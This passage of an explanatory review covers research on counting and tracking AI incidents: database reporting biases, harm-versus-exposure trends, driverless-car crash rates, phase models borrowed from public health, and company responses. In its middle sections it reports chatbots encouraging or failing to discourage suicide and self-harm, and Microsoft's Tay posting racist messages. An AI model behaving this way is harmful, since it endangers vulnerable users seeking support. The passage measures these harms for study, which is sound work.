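The share of harms that reach a database is even less certain. Mengesha and colleagues list six filters that a case has to pass. Somebody has to detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved, keep a record and pass it on. The database then has to pick up the report, and its editors have to decide that the case fits their definition. If half of the cases passed each filter, only one in 64 would be recorded. If the pass rate at each filter rose from 50% to 55%, the count would increase by 77% even if the number of harms stayed the same. Greater public interest in AI could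 be enough to raise the pass rates that much.

Press coverage of AI incidents can lead to more coverage. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the AI Incident Database published a blog post claiming that fraud using deepfakes (realistic fake images, videos or recordings of people) was now a "default business model". Four days later, a Guardian headline presented the claim as the finding of a study. Coverage like this encourages journalists to look for more cases, which may then enter the database.

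The AI Incident Database also depends on the habits of a few volunteers. Mengesha and colleagues report that 123 named contributors sent in 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions. According to Richards and colleagues, one frequent contributor said they stopped searching for articles about an incident when new ones added nothing or when they ran out of time. The software behind the OECD's monitor may treat articles about one event as separate incidents if they appear more than four days apart.

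A new legal reporting requirement can raise the number of reported incidents almost immediately, as the US order on automated-driving crashes did in 2021. Totals for past years also change because editors keep adding old cases to the database, so Stanford HAI warns that its figures may not match the database's current ones.

Surveys avoid some of these problems. In one that Stanford HAI ran with the consultancy McKinsey, the share of organisations reporting AI incidents was 8% in both 2024 and 2025, which suggests that incidents did not become more widespread. But among organisations that reported incidents, the share with three to five rose from 30% to 50%. The survey depends on what business leaders know and are willing to admit, and it covers harm that their organisations noticed rather than harm to the public.

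### Estimating harm and exposure separately

Mengesha and colleagues propose estimating how much harm occurs and how often people are exposed to it, then comparing how fast each changes. An analyst begins with a narrow question that states who is at risk, what exposes them, which harm to count and over what period. They use official figures where these exist, combine partial sources where they don't, and ask experts if the sources are too weak. If the experts' range of estimates is too wide, the analyst gives no answer.

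The two trends place each question in one of four categories:

- **Escalating:** harm per use is rising, and exposure is rising or steady.
- **Mitigating:** exposure is rising, but harm per use is steady or falling.
- **Concentrating:** exposure is falling, but harm per use is steady or rising.
- **Receding:** harm per use is falling, and exposure is falling or steady.

A "mitigating" problem can still be getting worse in total, as in the first version of the chatbot example.

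The researchers tested the method on driverless cars, for which US companies must report certain crashes. The number of relevant reports rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, while the estimated distance driven rose from 57 million miles to 187 million. The rate therefore fell from 9.4 reports per million miles to 5.4.

The distance driven in 2025 is uncertain. The researchers estimated it from figures published by Waymo, the largest operator, and the average of two conflicting estimates of Waymo's share of the industry. Depending on which estimate is used, the 2025 rate would be between about 4 and 7.5 incidents per million miles, which is still an improvement. This is a good result for the method, but few AI products have both compulsory reports and a natural unit of use such as the mile.

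Their main, harder example is how often chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, in conversations where Americans sought support. Searches of the two incident databases showed that a raw count can be a poor measure of harm. A model searched the AI Incident Database and found 2 matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. It estimated that the 12 entries covered between 10,014 and 110,025 harms, nearly all of them from two entries about general patterns, such as OpenAI's statement on how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts. The OECD's monitor had 77 matching entries for 2025, but only three individual cases remained after the researchers removed duplicates and general articles.

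They therefore built an estimate from other sources:

1. They estimated the number of Americans who use chatbots each week, from ChatGPT's user numbers and its share of web traffic.
2. They applied OpenAI's figure that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.
3. They used OpenAI's published test results to estimate how often the default model responded badly: 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

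The researchers estimated that there were about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. The number with a bad response rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, but the share fell from 60% to about 33% because total conversations grew faster. Allowing for errors in these estimates, they gave a 59% probability that the problem was "mitigating", 10% that it was "escalating" and 32% that nobody could tell which.

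The real share of bad responses was probably much lower than 60%, because OpenAI's percentages came from deliberately difficult test conversations. The trend would still hold if the tests exaggerated the problem equally for every version, but, as mentioned earlier, they probably favour OpenAI's newer models. The researchers also had to assume that other companies' chatbots were as safe as ChatGPT. The conclusion that chatbots became safer per conversation therefore depends heavily on OpenAI's account of its own progress. The figures also measure bad responses rather than injuries, and the method cannot show how many people acted on a bad response.

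The researchers did not answer two other questions. One was how often AI-assisted cyberattacks led to data breaches at large financial companies. Verizon's annual count of breaches fell from 117 to 50 at large financial firms but rose from 927 to 1,300 across the whole financial sector. Nobody knows how many attacks failed or how many used AI. The other was how often facial recognition led police to arrest the wrong person. Journalists and lawyers have documented some cases, but the last survey of how many US cities' police forces used the technology dates from 2020. To answer either question, a government would have to require better data on use as well as harm.

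### Tracking AI harms like a disease

Public health officials also have to act on incomplete counts. During an epidemic, they may not know how many people are infected, but they can often judge whether the disease is spreading, stable or declining. Abraham and colleagues suggest describing each kind of AI harm by its phase:

1. Nobody has recorded any incidents.
2. Incidents are rare.
3. Incidents are growing faster than use, without effective controls.
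4. Incidents have settled at a high level, without effective controls.
5. Incidents continue, but controls have made them less frequent or less severe.
6. Incidents are rare because the controls work.

Each phase calls for a different response, from close monitoring in the second to audits and compulsory reports later. The researchers correct the incident counts for late reports, growth in use and, where necessary, media attention. They then use statistical software to look for points where the pattern changes.

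To test this, they compared driverless-car cases in the AI Incident Database with the collision reports that companies must send to the state of California. The two barely moved together. The correlation between the monthly counts was 0.12, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one, and allowing for delays of up to six months raised it only to 0.20. The two sources put the same month in the same phase 15.3% of the time, compared with 9.7% by chance. (The researchers say that the comparison covers 85 months, but the dates they give span only 74.)

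This is strong evidence against using news-based counts to track safety, although the comparison is somewhat unfair. The database covers other states and includes Tesla cars that required human supervision, while the official reports cover autonomous vehicles in California. Some of the disagreement would therefore remain even if the press covered every crash.

Abraham and colleagues conclude that experts should decide the phase, using the statistics as one source among several. They tried this by reading the database entries and identifying when driverless cars arrived in California and when two companies expanded or withdrew. Two of their turning points, June 2022 and October 2023, fell within six months of changes the software found in the official data. The match is encouraging, but the researchers already knew the industry's history. In a fairer test, independent experts would judge the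 phase before seeing the official figures.

They also studied 296 deepfake incidents. The number of incidents surged in 2023, but after adjustments for media attention and use, the software placed the increase in March 2022. Incidents then stayed at the higher level for 43 months. To estimate use, the researchers counted how many people had bookmarked popular deepfake software on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. That measures interest among programmers, but scammers may use paid apps that aren't on GitHub. The exact date therefore deserves little confidence, although the researchers found a similar pattern when they varied their assumptions.

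Both proposals, like the test for harm that falls unevenly on different groups, would work much better if developers published how much people use each product.

### What organisations do after an incident

Even a perfect measure of harm would not show whether anyone learned from incident reports. Richards and colleagues looked for evidence of such learning in the AI Incident Database, which contained 962 incidents and 4,743 related reports in March 2025. Since 2023, its editors have tagged reports that contain a response from the organisation responsible.

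The editors had tagged 163 reports, covering 48 incidents, but the researchers found that 97% did not meet the database's own definition of an official response. Many recorded the reactions of victims, parents or politicians. In others, a spokesperson answered a journalist's question, often by blaming a supplier or a customer. For example, when a hospital algorithm for predicting sepsis made far more errors than its developer had advertised, the developer's spokesperson said that customers could tailor the algorithm to their own practice.

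Only five of the reports were official statements that companies had volunteered. They included Microsoft's blog post about Tay, a chatbot that posted racist messages within a day of its release, and an incident report about a security robot that collided with a 16-month-old boy. The companies promised to learn and improve, but according to Richards and colleagues, they did not explain what they had learned or what they would do differently.

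Knowing who was responsible did not make a response more likely. In 45% of all incidents, the developer had also deployed the system, so it was clear whom to ask, but this was true of only 33% of incidents with a tagged response. Cases where neither the developer nor the deployer was known, most of them deepfakes, were about three times as common among incidents with responses as in the whole database. After fake nude images of pupils circulated at a New Jersey high school, for example, the database recorded 21 responses, including action by parents, the school, the police and the local council.

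The changes that did happen often followed outside pressure. Detroit's police added safeguards to their use of facial recognition after three false arrests and a successful lawsuit. Richards and colleagues suggest that organisations get better treatment than individuals. Microsoft opened an investigation within a month when its software harmed another organisation, but it only published a blog post about the chatbot Tay. Two cases are too few to establish this, and the harms were quite different.

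The study shows that other developers can learn very little from these public responses, even though the AI Incident Database was meant to copy aviation, where investigators publish the causes of a crash in detail. The study cannot show how often companies fix problems, because a company may repair a model without announcing it. The database also depends on English-language news and on what its editors happened to tag.

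### How could anyone test an AI reporting scheme?

None of these AI studies compares harm before and after a reporting scheme began, or between similar places with and without one. The closest is an analysis by Abraham and colleagues of deepfake incidents after companies and governments introduced new rules, but it studied restrictions rather than reporting. Their adjusted measure fell after TikTok changed its policy in August 2020, but not after the EU's AI Act and other broad measures. The fall after TikTok's change is doubtful because the database contained almost no deepfake incidents in 2020, so a handful of cases could have produced the apparent improvement.

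A before-and-after study of the new reporting laws would be difficult. California's law is new, and the state has not yet published its first summary. A successful scheme may also persuade more people to report, which would make the problem seem worse. Mengesha and colleagues point out that no validated method yet exists for monitoring AI systems after release, so researchers would first have to agree on what to measure.

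Comparing places would be harder still. US states adopted data-breach laws in different years, so researchers can compare states with a law to states that did not yet have one. But if a complaint made under a California reporting law led a developer to retrain its model, people in Texas would get the improved version too. Harm might then fall equally in both states, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that California's law had achieved nothing.

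It might be better to compare faults instead of places. Testers could collect 200 minor faults in a model, such as wrong answers about library opening hours, and report 100 of them, chosen at random, to the developer. Three months later, they would ask the current model the same questions. If it had stopped making 60 of the reported mistakes but only 20 of the others, reporting would probably have caused most of the difference. The comparison would separate the effect of reporting from improvements the developer would have made anyway, and repeating it with several developers could show which of them act on reports. However, it would measure whether faults were fixed, not whether fewer people were harmed. It also could not show how developers handle the most serious faults, because testers would have to report anything dangerous at once.
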